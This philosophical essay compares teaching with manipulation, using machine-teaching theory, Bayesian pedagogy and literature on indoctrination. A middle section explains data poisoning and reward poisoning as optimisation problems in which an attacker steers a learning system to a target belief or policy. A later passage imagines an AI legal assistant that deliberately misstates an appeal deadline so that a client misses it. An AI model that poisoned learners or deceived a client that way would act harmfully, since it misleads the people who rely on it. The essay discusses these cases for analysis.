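# Criteria separating benevolent teaching from manipulation of a learner's beliefs

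## What teaching and manipulation have in common, and the four proposed tests

Teaching and manipulation are both deliberate ways of changing what somebody else believes. Philosophers of education have argued for about a century over where to draw the line between them, and moral philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since run into the same problem. Extreme cases are easy to tell apart, but the difference is hard to define because good teachers also do the things that first come to mind as marks of a manipulator (planning the effect in advance, holding things back, and making use of how people think).

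Machine teaching is the mathematical problem of finding the set of examples that leads a given learner to a given belief with the least effort. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a geologist who wants her students to tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She knows the boundaries between the classes but cannot put them directly into the students' minds, so she chooses rock samples to show them. The better she understands how they learn, the better she can choose. If she expects them to sort by colour, for example, she might show them a dark basalt, a dark shale and a dark slate, one from each class, so that colour doesn't help.

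Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which a particular model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. Every figure on the chart may be correct. But suppose the salesman chose those competitors because he expects the buyer to take them for a fair sample of the market. Then he has done what the geologist did. Each has a target belief that the other person is meant to end up with, decides what that person will see, and succeeds by predicting how that person will interpret it. The formal literature calls both of them teachers, using the word without implying approval for anyone who deliberately chooses what a learner sees or hears in order to change the learner's beliefs.

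All teaching requires selecting what to show the learner, so selection alone can hardly be what makes manipulation wrong. In the experiment reported in *What Makes a Good Example* (2026), adults had to teach a learner using only one to three examples. Under that limit, someone teaching "mammal" could show bats and whales to mark the extremes, dogs and cats as typical cases, or otters and elephants for the variation in between, and none of these is the neutral choice.

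But choosing which evidence to show can have a large effect. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, study a sender who sees a pool of evidence, may show only a few pieces and cannot fake any. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth is, and shows the most favourable pieces in the equilibrium the paper analyses. Suppose a mediocre furnace does well in one test out of five. If the salesman runs three tests and shows all three, the chance that they all look good is less than 1%. If he runs fifty and shows the best three, the chance is more than 99%, even though every result is genuine. Farina and colleagues' laboratory experiments included pools of three and fifty, and the receivers knew both the size of the pool and the number of pieces shown. The receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, but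 still guessed too high.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person good reasons to weigh for herself, and coercion, which forces or threatens her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, introduces the idea with Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. He has run out of reasons and is unwilling to use force, but he can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, or get her to doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation.

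Few people would object to dressing up for a job interview, or to showing drivers graphic pictures of what happens to people who text at the wheel, though neither is rational persuasion or coercion. The working definition therefore adds a moral condition, so that manipulation is deliberate influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and is open to moral objection. People still disagree about whether the objection is that the influence bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them.

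Inon (2022), in *Benign Manipulation in Education*, points out that coercion works mostly on behaviour. A death threat gives a person an excellent reason to act as if he believed in God, but no reason to believe in him. Coercion alone therefore seldom plants a belief, so when belief is the aim, the hard cases lie on manipulation's border with persuasion rather than its border with coercion.

Inon came to the subject through his own teaching. In his first teaching job he told students he was sure they could do things when he was not sure at all, exaggerated the importance of exams, and taught that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees, which is false on the surface of a sphere. He felt, he writes, "more like a sleek salesman than an educator". When he mentioned his topic to people, they often asked whether all education is a form of manipulation. The question is hard to dismiss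 because reasoning with someone in the ideal way takes time, evidence, and a listener who can follow the argument and is willing to make the effort, and much ordinary teaching goes to people who cannot follow it yet.

### Which influences are manipulative, and when that is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two easily confused questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. Answering the first does not settle the second. For example, an interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where she has hidden a bomb has clearly manipulated her, but it is hard to maintain that he should not have.

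Asking whether the person ended up better or worse off does not settle the evaluation question. The terrorist gains nothing from the interrogation, yet it seems justified. Manipulation can also be objectionable when it benefits the person. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. On balance he probably does the right thing, but it would be better if he found another way. If manipulating Tonya could be wrong only because it harmed her, there would be nothing to regret. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that its being manipulative counts against it even when other considerations outweigh that.

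The long argument over "nudges" is similar. Nudges are small, non-coercive changes in how someone presents a choice, meant to get people to choose better. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, may well steer the patient towards the right decision, but people still disagree about whether the surgeon manipulated him.

Inon, following the philosopher Marcia Baron among others, holds that in many cases manipulation needs no justification and so leaves nothing to regret. He defines benign manipulation as intentional influence that is neither coercion nor ideal reasoning, and that the manipulator has good reason to believe will benefit the other person. One of his examples comes from Rousseau's *Emile*. A boy doubts that astronomy is useful, so his tutor takes him for a walk in the woods before lunch, pretends that they are lost, and lets the hungry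 boy work out the way home from the noon shadows. The boy learns something true and useful, though the emergency is fake. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan gives the lighter example of Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence so much that his friends pay to do it for him. She grants that this does no harm, though people still call it manipulation.

Even Inon, who defines benign manipulation by its expected benefit, does not think that benefit settles whether a particular case was appropriate. He judges that by its consequences, its effect on both parties' understanding of the situation, and whether it breaches the trust between them. Writers who disagree about whether manipulation is suspect by default thus agree that acting for someone's own good does not settle whether manipulating them was appropriate.

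### Indoctrination and its four criteria

Philosophers of education have mostly debated this distinction under the name "indoctrination", meaning teaching that fails as teaching, for example by fixing a belief regardless of the evidence. *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007) traces how people used "education" and "indoctrination" as synonyms until a decade or two into the twentieth century. A 1901 dictionary defines indoctrination as "instruction, formal teaching", and in 1909 an American educationist still wrote openly that schools should "implant" Anglo-Saxon ideas of law and order in the children of immigrants.

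The change came with the philosopher John Dewey and the Progressive education movement, which called for student-centred schooling. By 1915 Dewey was objecting that authoritarian schools bred docility and submission. *Prohibition, Accommodation or Transformation* (Wareham, 2017) cites a historical review that partly attributes the change to the First World War, which sharpened Americans' sense of the difference between democratic and absolutist practices. Some resisted the new usage. In 1937 the Catholic writer W. I. McGucken observed that schools indoctrinate children with the multiplication table without objection, and he made no apology for doing the same with religion.

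By 1964 the pejorative sense of "indoctrination" had prevailed, and the philosopher John Wilson described it as "something pernicious, though we are not quite sure what". The debate that followed produced four criteria. Wilson used content, asking whether the beliefs taught were rational, and Antony Flew went further, holding that indoctrination requires doctrines. Others used method, such as appealing to an absolute authority or quietly removing relevant evidence. Ivan Snook used the teacher's intention, and a fourth group, which includes Wareham, used the outcome, meaning how the pupil ends up holding the belief. In *Indoctrination*, a short survey of the field, Ranalli sorts current theories under content, method and outcome, with no category for intention.

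In practice the criteria are hard to separate. Snook imagined a head teacher who hears that the children in one class are reciting. If they are chanting the spelling of "enough", he goes back to his desk, but if they are chanting that the Prime Minister is a scoundrel, he starts to worry. The method is the same in both cases, so his worry must come at least partly from the content, or from what the content suggests about the teacher's purpose.

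Lang is sceptical of the whole enterprise. He thinks the philosophers who believed they were clarifying a concept were building one to protect a liberal ideal, the individual who reasons for himself. Their criteria may still be right, but no one can defend them simply by appealing to what the word means, because it meant something else within living memory of the people who began the debate. We should judge each criterion by how well it handles cases.

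### The four tests

Four tests recur across these literatures, and each fits in a sentence.

- An influence passes the truth test if the target belief is true and so is the evidence the teacher shows for it.
- It passes the endorsement test if the learner approves of the way the teacher produced the belief, or would approve with full information.
- It passes the rational-channel test if it changes the belief by engaging the learner's capacity to weigh reasons, rather than by a route that bypasses that capacity.
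- It passes the incentives test if what the teacher stands to gain depends on the learner's getting the matter right, rather than on the learner's adopting the target belief whatever the truth is.

The truth test addresses the question Wilson and Flew raised about content, and the rational channel test addresses the question about method. The incentives test uses incentives as a proxy for intention, because an outsider can seldom see what a furnace salesman intends but can often find out whether he works on commission. The endorsement test corresponds less closely to the outcome criterion. Both concern the learner rather than the teacher, but the outcome criterion concerns the grounds on which she now holds the belief, while endorsement concerns what she thinks of how she came to hold it. The endorsement test also comes partly from arguments in moral philosophy about whether an autonomous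 person would agree to being manipulated.

### What a good criterion has to do

A useful criterion must allow ordinary teaching, including its untidy practices. Teachers drill multiplication tables and teach that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees without mentioning spheres. Parents teach toddlers that the stove is dangerous before the toddlers can weigh the evidence. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, adds that teaching develops the capacity for open-minded deliberation, and that even a teacher who leaves the classroom walls bare has made a choice that shapes the students. A criterion that allowed influence only on people who can already reason for themselves would classify teaching in every primary school as manipulation.

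A criterion must also count clear cases of manipulation, such as Iago leaving a handkerchief where it will convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, or Irving wearing down Tonya's confidence in her own judgment. These two demands tend to conflict, because a criterion broad enough to cover all of Irving's tactics will probably also cover the job applicant in a good suit.

Finally, people who cannot read minds must be able to apply the test. Inon asks how a customer can know whether a shoe seller recommends a pair because it suits him or because it brings the most profit. Even a customer who has learned to judge shoe sellers may not know how to judge a doctor who recommends a drug. The problem is sharper in the experiment by Farina and colleagues. Most senders showed their best evidence whether or not the truth was favourable, but a minority, whom the researchers call deception averse,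 did so only when it was. A receiver who saw three excellent results therefore could not tell from the message whether they came from a scrupulous sender with a good product or an ordinary sender with a poor one. In other cases, there is no intention to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells more. It may settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them, though neither the algorithm nor its designer intended them.

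## Formal models of a teacher, and why they also describe an attacker

An outsider can seldom tell what a teacher intends, so an account of teaching that does not mention intentions, such as machine teaching, is useful. Machine teaching represents the teacher as a target, a stock of possible examples and a measure of the effort needed to show them. Computer scientists use it to describe both tutoring software and attacks on spam filters. If teaching and manipulation differed in structure, we would expect to find the difference here.

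### Machine teaching step by step

Ordinary machine learning starts from data and searches for the belief that fits them best. Machine teaching starts from the belief and searches for the data. The teacher already has the target belief, written θ*, and knows the learner's algorithm A, the rule by which the learner turns any set of examples into a belief. For a computer, A is a program. For the geologist's students it would be a psychological model of how people sort rocks. The teacher looks for a teaching set D, meaning the examples to show, and the learner ends up with the belief θ̂ = A(D). Zhu and colleagues write the general problem like this:

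minimise over D: TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

The teaching risk measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with what the learner ends up believing. In the simplest case it is the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*. The teaching cost may be the number of examples, or it may count difficult examples more heavily than easy ones. The weight η sets how much the cost matters to the teacher.

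The problem has two levels because the learner is usually solving a problem too, which is to find the belief that best fits D. To score a lesson, the teacher has to work out what the learner would conclude from it. The teacher scores other possible lessons the same way and keeps the one with the lowest total. Even simple versions of this search can be very hard to compute.

Zhu and colleagues compare the teacher's task to sending a coded message. The learner's algorithm is a decoder that the teacher cannot change, and the teacher looks for the shortest message that decodes to θ*. The teacher's success therefore depends heavily on knowing how the learner learns. A teacher with only a rough idea of this can quiz the student and use the answers to refine that idea before continuing. A teacher with no idea can try one lesson after another and keep whatever works, as the web-page algorithm in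 the previous section does with shoppers.

The standard example is a learner who has to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. Items below the cut-off are negative, and the rest are positive. Suppose the cut-off is at 0.3 and the learner needs to locate it to within 0.001. A passive learner receives random items with correct labels and can conclude only that the cut-off lies between the highest negative item and the lowest positive one. With n items, the gap between those two is typically about 1/n, so the learner needs about 1,000 items.

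A learner who can ask questions does much better. She asks about 0.5 and hears "positive", then asks about 0.25 and hears "negative", halving the remaining interval each time. After ten questions, the interval is 1/1,024 wide. But a teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, say 0.2995 (negative) and 0.3005 (positive), because every cut-off that fits both lies between them. Two examples would still be enough if the learner needed an accuracy of one millionth.

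The learner needs so few examples only because of what the teacher knows, so she depends on the teacher. After 1,000 random items, she would have seen the whole scale and would probably have noticed if there were more negative items around 0.8. With only two examples close to 0.3, she hasn't seen the rest of the scale, so she is right only if the teacher is right and there really is a single cut-off.

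The *teaching dimension* of a belief is the size of the smallest teaching set that rules out every alternative the learner is considering. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu calculate it in *How Do Humans Teach* for cut-offs on a finite list of items. It is two for most cut-offs, but one when every item has the same label. If all the items are positive, for example, showing the learner that the lowest one is positive settles the rest. The teaching dimension of a family of beliefs is that of its hardest member, which here is two. It need not grow with the complexity of the subject. One standard algorithm draws its boundary midway between the closest examples of the two classes, so two well-placed examples can teach it a flat boundary in a space with any number of dimensions.

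The cost term can also represent the learner's limits. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) gives an example in which the learner has trouble telling similar items apart, so two examples a distance ε apart take c/ε in effort. Moving them closer together makes the lesson more precise but harder to follow. The total, log ε + c/ε, is lowest when ε = c, so the best teacher places the examples that far apart. This looks like consideration for a struggling pupil, but when an attacker sets up the same problem, the cost term represents the risk of getting caught.

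### Bayesian pedagogy

Most work on machine teaching assumes a *naive learner*, who treats the examples as if nobody had selected them. But people often know that someone is teaching them, and Bayesian pedagogy is a model that allows for this. The learner has some degree of confidence in each of several hypotheses and updates it by Bayes' rule, which shifts confidence towards the hypotheses that made the observed examples more probable. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, assume that a teacher who wants to convey the hypothesis h chooses the examples d with a probability that follows this rule:

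P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)ᵅ

The teacher is more likely to show a set of examples the more confident it would make the learner in h. The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favours the best sets. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the sets that fit h. At α = 1, the probability of showing a set is proportional to the confidence it would produce. As α approaches infinity, the teacher shows only the best sets. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout.

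*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the rule with the concept "even numbers". Someone drawing even numbers at random from a finite list is as likely to draw {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}, but a learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

For example, suppose the learner is undecided between "even numbers up to 202" and "only the number 2". There are 101 even numbers up to 202, so the chance of drawing 2 three times in a row is about one in a million under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. The learner therefore gives "even numbers" a probability of about one in a million after seeing {2, 2, 2}, and a probability of 1 after seeing {2, 18, 202}. With α = 1, the teacher is about a million times more likely to show {2, 18, 202} than {2, 2, 2}.

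An *aware learner*, who knows that a teacher chose the examples and takes the teacher's purpose into account, updates in a different way:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

P(h) is the learner's confidence in h beforehand. Each formula contains the other, since the teacher's choice depends on what the learner would infer and the learner's inference depends on what the teacher would choose. Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who picks at random among the examples that fit h. They work out what a learner would infer from that teacher, then what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat both steps until the probabilities stop changing.

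They work through a small case, which can be pictured as a strip of three squares. Some unbroken run of squares is "in", which gives six possibilities, and the teacher reveals two squares. Suppose all three are in. If the teacher reveals the left pair, the run might still stop at the second square, so a naive learner gives the right answer a probability of 1/2. The same is true for the right pair. If the teacher reveals the two ends, only one possibility remains, so the probability is 1. With α = 1, the teacher should therefore reveal the ends half the time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time.

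Now suppose an aware learner sees that the first square is in and the third is out. The run could be the first square alone or the first two. If it were the first alone, the teacher would have done better to reveal that the second was out, so the learner leans towards the first two. Her inference from what the teacher did not show is justified only if the teacher is trying to help.

### Whether people teach this way

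Shafto and colleagues tested the model on university students. In one experiment, 18 students taught the position of a rectangle on a screen by clicking on points, which the computer marked as inside or outside. No learner was present. After adjusting for area, the researchers found 87% of the inside points in the rectangle's corners and 97% of the outside points close to its edge. The model predicts this clustering, whereas random choice would have scattered the points evenly.

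In another experiment, 28 people chose three of 27 lines to show someone which lengths were typical of an invented kind of object. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one, although three lines drawn at random would usually all be of medium length. In a third experiment, 30 students taught which of three variables caused which by choosing two to switch on, one after the other. The model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.94 to 0.97. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because there were only six possible pairs for each causal pattern and a few popular choices account for most of the fit.

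The results for learners were more mixed. People who were told that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle tended to draw it with those points in its corners, while people who had picked the points themselves did not. But when one point was inside and one outside, only those who had first taken a turn as teacher placed the inside point where the model predicted. People seem to reason about a teacher's choices in some cases but not others.

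Ho and colleagues applied the model to demonstrations. They recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments and asked some to do a task and others to show a partner how to do it. In the first experiment, the task was to reach one of three goals on a grid. People showing a partner took the route that best distinguished their goal from the other two on 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

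In the second, some coloured tiles were safe and others deducted points. People who were showing revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Walking back and forth over safe tiles gains nothing in itself, but it shows an observer that they are safe. A standard program that infers goals from behaviour also learned the true rewards better from these demonstrations, although it was not designed to learn from a teacher.

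Khan and colleagues found that people do not follow the theory when they teach cut-offs. They asked 31 people to arrange photographs of objects by how easy each would be to pick up with one hand, and then to teach a humanlike robot the concept "graspable" using as few photographs as they felt necessary. In theory, two photographs would be enough, one on each side of the boundary, but nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable, and on average they used about eight photographs. Most said they wanted to start with clear examples.

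They may have had a good reason, because a real learner does not know in advance which feature matters. Suppose the robot considers both graspability and colour, and chooses at random among all the cut-offs on either feature that fit what it has seen. If it sees two objects right at the boundary of graspability that differ in colour by a third of the scale, almost all the cut-offs that fit are on colour, and the robot does no better than a coin toss on new objects. If the two objects are instead at opposite extremes of graspability, Khan and colleagues' formula gives an error rate of about 31%. The two-example lesson at the boundary is therefore best only for a learner who already knows which feature matters.

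Shafto and colleagues' model also predicts examples away from the boundary when the learner might confuse similar items. So people select examples with a learner in mind, even though they do not solve the textbook problem exactly. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found the same in a more realistic task, where people taught text-search patterns by giving strings that do or do not match. The helpful examples came in clusters that independent random draws would not produce. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) point out that this kind of help has a drawback, because children learn the target quickly but consider fewer alternatives.

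### The same problem with another target

Data poisoning means altering the examples on which a learning system trains, so that it learns what an attacker wants. Zhu and colleagues describe a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold as people's legitimate email changes. An attacker who knows how it adjusts can send it messages designed to move the threshold until certain spam gets through. Attackers usually change an existing training set rather than write a whole one, and they keep the changes small so that nobody notices.

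Attackers can also teach behaviour. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives rewards and settles on the *policy*, or rule for what to do in each situation, that earns the most. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes it better than every other policy by at least a margin ε. The paper proves that such a change always exists. If the attacker can change only the outcomes of actions, and not the rewards, there may be no solution.

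The table compares these problems with the simplest form of machine teaching. ‖D‖₀ is the number of examples in the lesson, and the other double bars denote the size of a difference or change.

| | Teaching by examples | Data poisoning | Reward poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher chooses | a teaching set D | changes δ to existing data D₀ | new rewards R to replace the originals R₀ |
| to minimise | ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η‖D‖₀ | ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖ | ‖R − R₀‖ |
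| subject to | θ̂ = A(D) | θ̂ = A(D₀ + δ) | the target policy earns at least ε more than any other |

In the first two columns, the teacher minimises both the distance between the learner's belief and θ* and the cost of teaching, and can only work through the learner's own algorithm. These columns differ only in what θ* stands for and what counts as a cost. The third column makes the target a requirement and minimises only the cost, which is another standard way to write a machine teaching problem. Zhu and colleagues call data poisoning a special case of machine teaching, and Rakhsha and colleagues say that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher. They write of "teaching (forcing)" the victim to follow the target policy.

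One of Zhu's examples shows how completely the models of a teacher and an attacker overlap. A learner knows that some numbers come from one of two sources, A or B, and thinks the two equally likely. The numbers have a mean of −1/4 if they come from A and +1/4 if they come from B, with a variance of 1/2 in both cases. They could be test results for a furnace's running costs, compared with the average furnace, so that A is a furnace that is cheap to run and B an expensive one. The learner is then a buyer, and someone wants the buyer to believe that the furnace is cheap to run. That person may show only results between −1 and +1, and incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each result shown.

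If s is the sum of the results shown, the buyer's confidence that the furnace is cheap is 1/(1 + eˢ). Every result should therefore be −1, the lowest possible value. With n such results, the total to minimise is log(1 + e⁻ⁿ) + 0.1n, which is lowest at n = 2. After seeing two results of −1, the buyer is 88% sure that the furnace is cheap.

The calculation doesn't use whether the furnace is actually cheap. A consumer adviser who knows it is cheap and a salesman who knows it is expensive face the same problem and show the same two results. The salesman may not have to invent them, since about 4% of the expensive furnace's results are −1 or lower.

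Reward poisoning can also describe innocent teaching. Suppose a child gets 5 units of enjoyment from video games and 3 from practising the piano, and someone wants practice to come out ahead by 1. The difference between them has to change by 3. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, that person should make games 1.5 units less rewarding and practice 1.5 units more rewarding. A parent who limits games a little and praises practice is making the same kind of changes as an attacker with this goal.

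### Whether the equations hide a difference

The penalty on changes is a reason to suspect an attacker, since honest teachers have no need for stealth, but it is not proof. The formula measures how large the changes are, not whether anyone is hiding them, and a lecturer revising a course also prefers to change as little as possible. An attacker who does not fear getting caught can drop the penalty altogether.

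*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the extended version of Rakhsha and colleagues' paper, draws a more promising distinction. It contrasts poisoning with *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Poisoning does change the best policy, so one can tell the two apart by checking whether the best policy stays the same.

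However, the check uses the original rewards as the standard of what is good for the learner. The parent at the piano also changes which action is best, so by this standard she counts as a poisoner. Defending her requires arguing that the child's enjoyment this afternoon was the wrong thing to measure, and the equations can't be used to decide whether it was.

Bayesian pedagogy assumes a helpful teacher from the start, which may make it look safer. Shafto and colleagues suppose that the teacher knows the correct answer and wants the learner to reach it. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) defines cooperation as the teacher and learner sharing the goal that the learner infer the intended hypothesis. But these assumptions are about who is using the formula, and if h is a false hypothesis, the formula ranks the available examples by how well they would convince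 the learner of it.

The parameter α also does not separate helpful teachers from harmful ones. Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner might estimate a person's α from the examples that person gives, and so find out whether the person is helpful. This would identify someone who chooses examples carelessly, but not a determined deceiver, who has a high α and a false h.

This result rules out some tempting criteria for manipulation, though it is fair to call it trivial, since a method for reaching a goal doesn't usually determine whether the goal is good. Planning the effect in advance, fitting the message to the listener, predicting mistakes and showing no more than necessary are all part of the solution whether the target is good or bad, so none of them can be what makes an influence manipulative. Zhu and colleagues do sort teachers from "angelic" to "adversarial" by intention, but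 they do so in words, and the general equation has no symbol for intention.

### What each test would read off the model

The truth test checks whether θ* matches the world. Zhu defines θ* as the true model that will generate the learner's future cases, but he also applies the theory to adversaries who want to mislead a learning system, and their target is not the truth. Whoever applies the test therefore has to find out separately whether θ* is true. The test also applies to D, because the general problem allows a teacher to attach false labels to the examples.

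The model's closest equivalent to the endorsement test is whether the learner knows that someone is teaching her. A naive learner does not know this, so she can neither approve of the teacher's method nor object to it. Zhu and colleagues note that the great majority of machine teaching problems involve naive learners, which in security applications means a victim who does not expect an attack. An aware learner may still dislike what the teacher is doing, but the model has no variable for whether she does.

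The rational-channel test concerns A, the way the learner updates. If A is Bayes' rule, the examples change the learner's belief by serving as evidence. But the general problem allows any A. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) found that training a teacher and a student together, both neural networks, produced lessons that people could not interpret. The networks can settle on a private code, in which a picture of a giraffe might stand for "dog". The student would then reach the right answer, but the picture would give it no reason to believe that answer. When Milli and colleagues trained the student first, on random examples, and then trained the teacher, the teacher learned to indicate a rectangle with points near its opposite corners, much as people do.

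The incentives test is based on the teaching risk. If the risk is just the distance from a fixed θ*, the teacher is an *advocate*, someone whose payoff depends only on what the learner comes to believe, whatever the truth is. This formal definition fits both the geologist and the furnace salesman, so the test must also cover how the target was chosen and whether the teacher would gain from changing it if it turned out to be wrong.

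Zhu and colleagues also allow the risk to be the learner's error rate on new cases, with no fixed target. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) scores the teacher by how well the learner does at the learner's own goal, minus a penalty for the demonstration. The teacher has to infer that goal from the learner's past behavior. A teacher scored this way gains nothing from planting a belief unless it helps the learner reach the goal she already had.

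## Whether the belief, and the evidence for it, is true

The consumer adviser and the furnace salesman solve the same equation and show the buyer the same two results. They differ only in that the adviser's furnace really is cheap to run, and the truth test uses this difference to separate teaching from manipulation.

There is a good case for using truth as a criterion, because people generally want their beliefs to be true. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) builds a theory of manipulation on this idea. In this theory, the ideal for a belief is to be true, and the ideal for an emotion is to suit the facts. Manipulating someone means trying to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from such ideals, which Noggle calls leading her astray.

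This would explain why nobody has managed to list the manipulative methods. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is appealing to the listener's emotions. Jack does the same when he tries to bully his anxious partner Jill into spending the holidays with his family by reminding her that she may lose her job. Noggle counts only Jack as a manipulator, because only Jack is trying to make something matter more to the decision than it should.

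False beliefs also do damage beyond their own subject. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, points out that people use their existing beliefs as premises, so even valid reasoning can lead them further from the truth. For example, someone who thinks the earth is nearly flat cannot design a working GPS, however carefully she reasons.

Finally, an outsider can often check whether a belief is true. For example, a laboratory can test a salesman's claims about a furnace by running it, even though the buyer cannot tell what the salesman intends.

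### Honest mistakes

If the only criterion is whether the target belief is true, a sincere but mistaken teacher fails it just as a swindler does. In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) describe a client who asks a legal assistant how long she has to appeal a decision. Relying on an outdated rule, the assistant tells her 30 days, when the limit is 15.

Icard and colleagues separate what the speaker believes from what is true. The assistant's answer is honest but false. Suppose another assistant wants the client to miss her deadline. It believes the limit is 15 days and tells her 30, unaware that the limit changed to 30 that morning. This answer is dishonest but true, so it would pass a test that checked only whether the client's resulting belief was true.

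Noggle judges an influence by what the influencer thinks is true, relevant and appropriate for the other person. He rejects two alternative standards, objective ideals and the ideals of the person being influenced. Objective ideals come with no agreed procedure for deciding what is relevant to a situation or how much anger it calls for. He rejects both standards partly to keep manipulation parallel to lying. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying, and Noggle thinks he is not manipulating anyone either. Noggle also argues that if people could manipulate without knowing it, there would be little point in telling them not to.

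The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly holds, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows they are bad. Jason Hanna instead uses an objective standard based on whether the reason or state of mind is actually faulty, so an influencer's sincerity is no defence. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

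Noggle accepts the uncomfortable result that, on his account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator, although the racist may be doing something worse than a cynic who only pretends to share the fear. A sincere advertiser, "if any such there be", is not a manipulator either. Noggle answers that racism is a vice in its own right, and that we can condemn it without calling it manipulation.

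More seriously, this version loses the truth test's practical advantage. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle admits that outsiders can seldom know this. He concludes that society would do better to teach people to feel guilty about manipulating than to try to punish them for it, which may be good moral advice but doesn't help the furnace buyer.

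Sincerity during a lesson can also be insufficient once the lesson is over. Suppose the legal assistant learns the correct rule a week later, while there is still time to appeal. Icard and colleagues prove that a duty to assert only what one believes never requires him to correct himself, because he believed the answer when he gave it. They add a second duty not to let someone go on believing what the speaker no longer believes.

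They compare this with judging the assistant by the consequences. While the client can still appeal, both standards require him to tell her. After the 15 days, a correction can no longer prevent the harm, so only the second duty still requires one. Noggle could reach part of this result too, since he counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation. This matters for teaching because pupils may rely on a lesson for decades. A teacher who discovers in June that September's lesson was wrong has not deceived anyone yet, but she will if she decides not to correct it.

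### What a teacher may present as settled

Michael Hand, a philosopher of education, judges teaching by the evidence for a claim rather than by the teacher's sincerity. His proposal, as Tillson sets it out, is an *epistemic criterion* for *directive* teaching, which is teaching intended to persuade students that a claim is true or false. If people know that a claim is true, a teacher whose lesson covers it should teach it as true. If they do not know, but the claim has enough support to be taken seriously, the teacher should help students understand it without trying to persuade them either way. The same rule applies to science, religion, politics and morals.

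Tillson finds two arguments for the criterion in Hand's work. The first is that a teacher who stays neutral about a well-supported claim teaches students that evidence does not settle questions. If she is neutral whenever people disagree, her students may conclude that beliefs are justified by consensus. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith reply that students need not draw this conclusion. When a mathematics teacher sets a problem and keeps the answer to herself, her students still believe there is an answer and think she wants them to find it.

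Hand's second argument is that if the evidence for a claim is not decisive, a teacher can get students to believe it only by non-rational means, which would be indoctrination. He makes an exception for teachers whom the students regard as authorities on the subject. Tillson objects that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. Hand himself says that reasonable people disagree about religion. If some of them reached their beliefs through a reasonable reading of the evidence, a teacher could presumably offer students the same reading.

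This seems right, and it leaves the criterion without the support Hand gave it. Tillson defends a narrower version for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or ignorant would greatly affect someone's life. He imagines that only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer and asks why nobody warned him, and his doctor replies, "you never asked". The doctor has said nothing false, but has clearly done wrong. So for claims of this kind, Tillson thinks teachers have a duty to teach what the evidence settles and not to present open questions as settled.

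Tillson also worries that Hand's version depends too heavily on intention. Two teachers might say and do exactly the same things in class, and only one of them would break the rule. Tillson would rather look at what teachers do, such as which answers they mark wrong, which students they nod at and whether they say "we believe" or "I believe". Observers can see these things, so his version is easier to check than Noggle's.

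Whether a sincere teacher of a falsehood meets the criterion depends on how we read it. If only known truths may be taught as true, every such teacher fails, because nobody can know something false. But Tillson says the more accurate standard is whether the evidence makes denial irrational. A physics teacher in 1880 who presented Newton's laws as exactly true would meet that standard, although the laws are not exactly true. The legal assistant would not, because he could have looked up the current rule.

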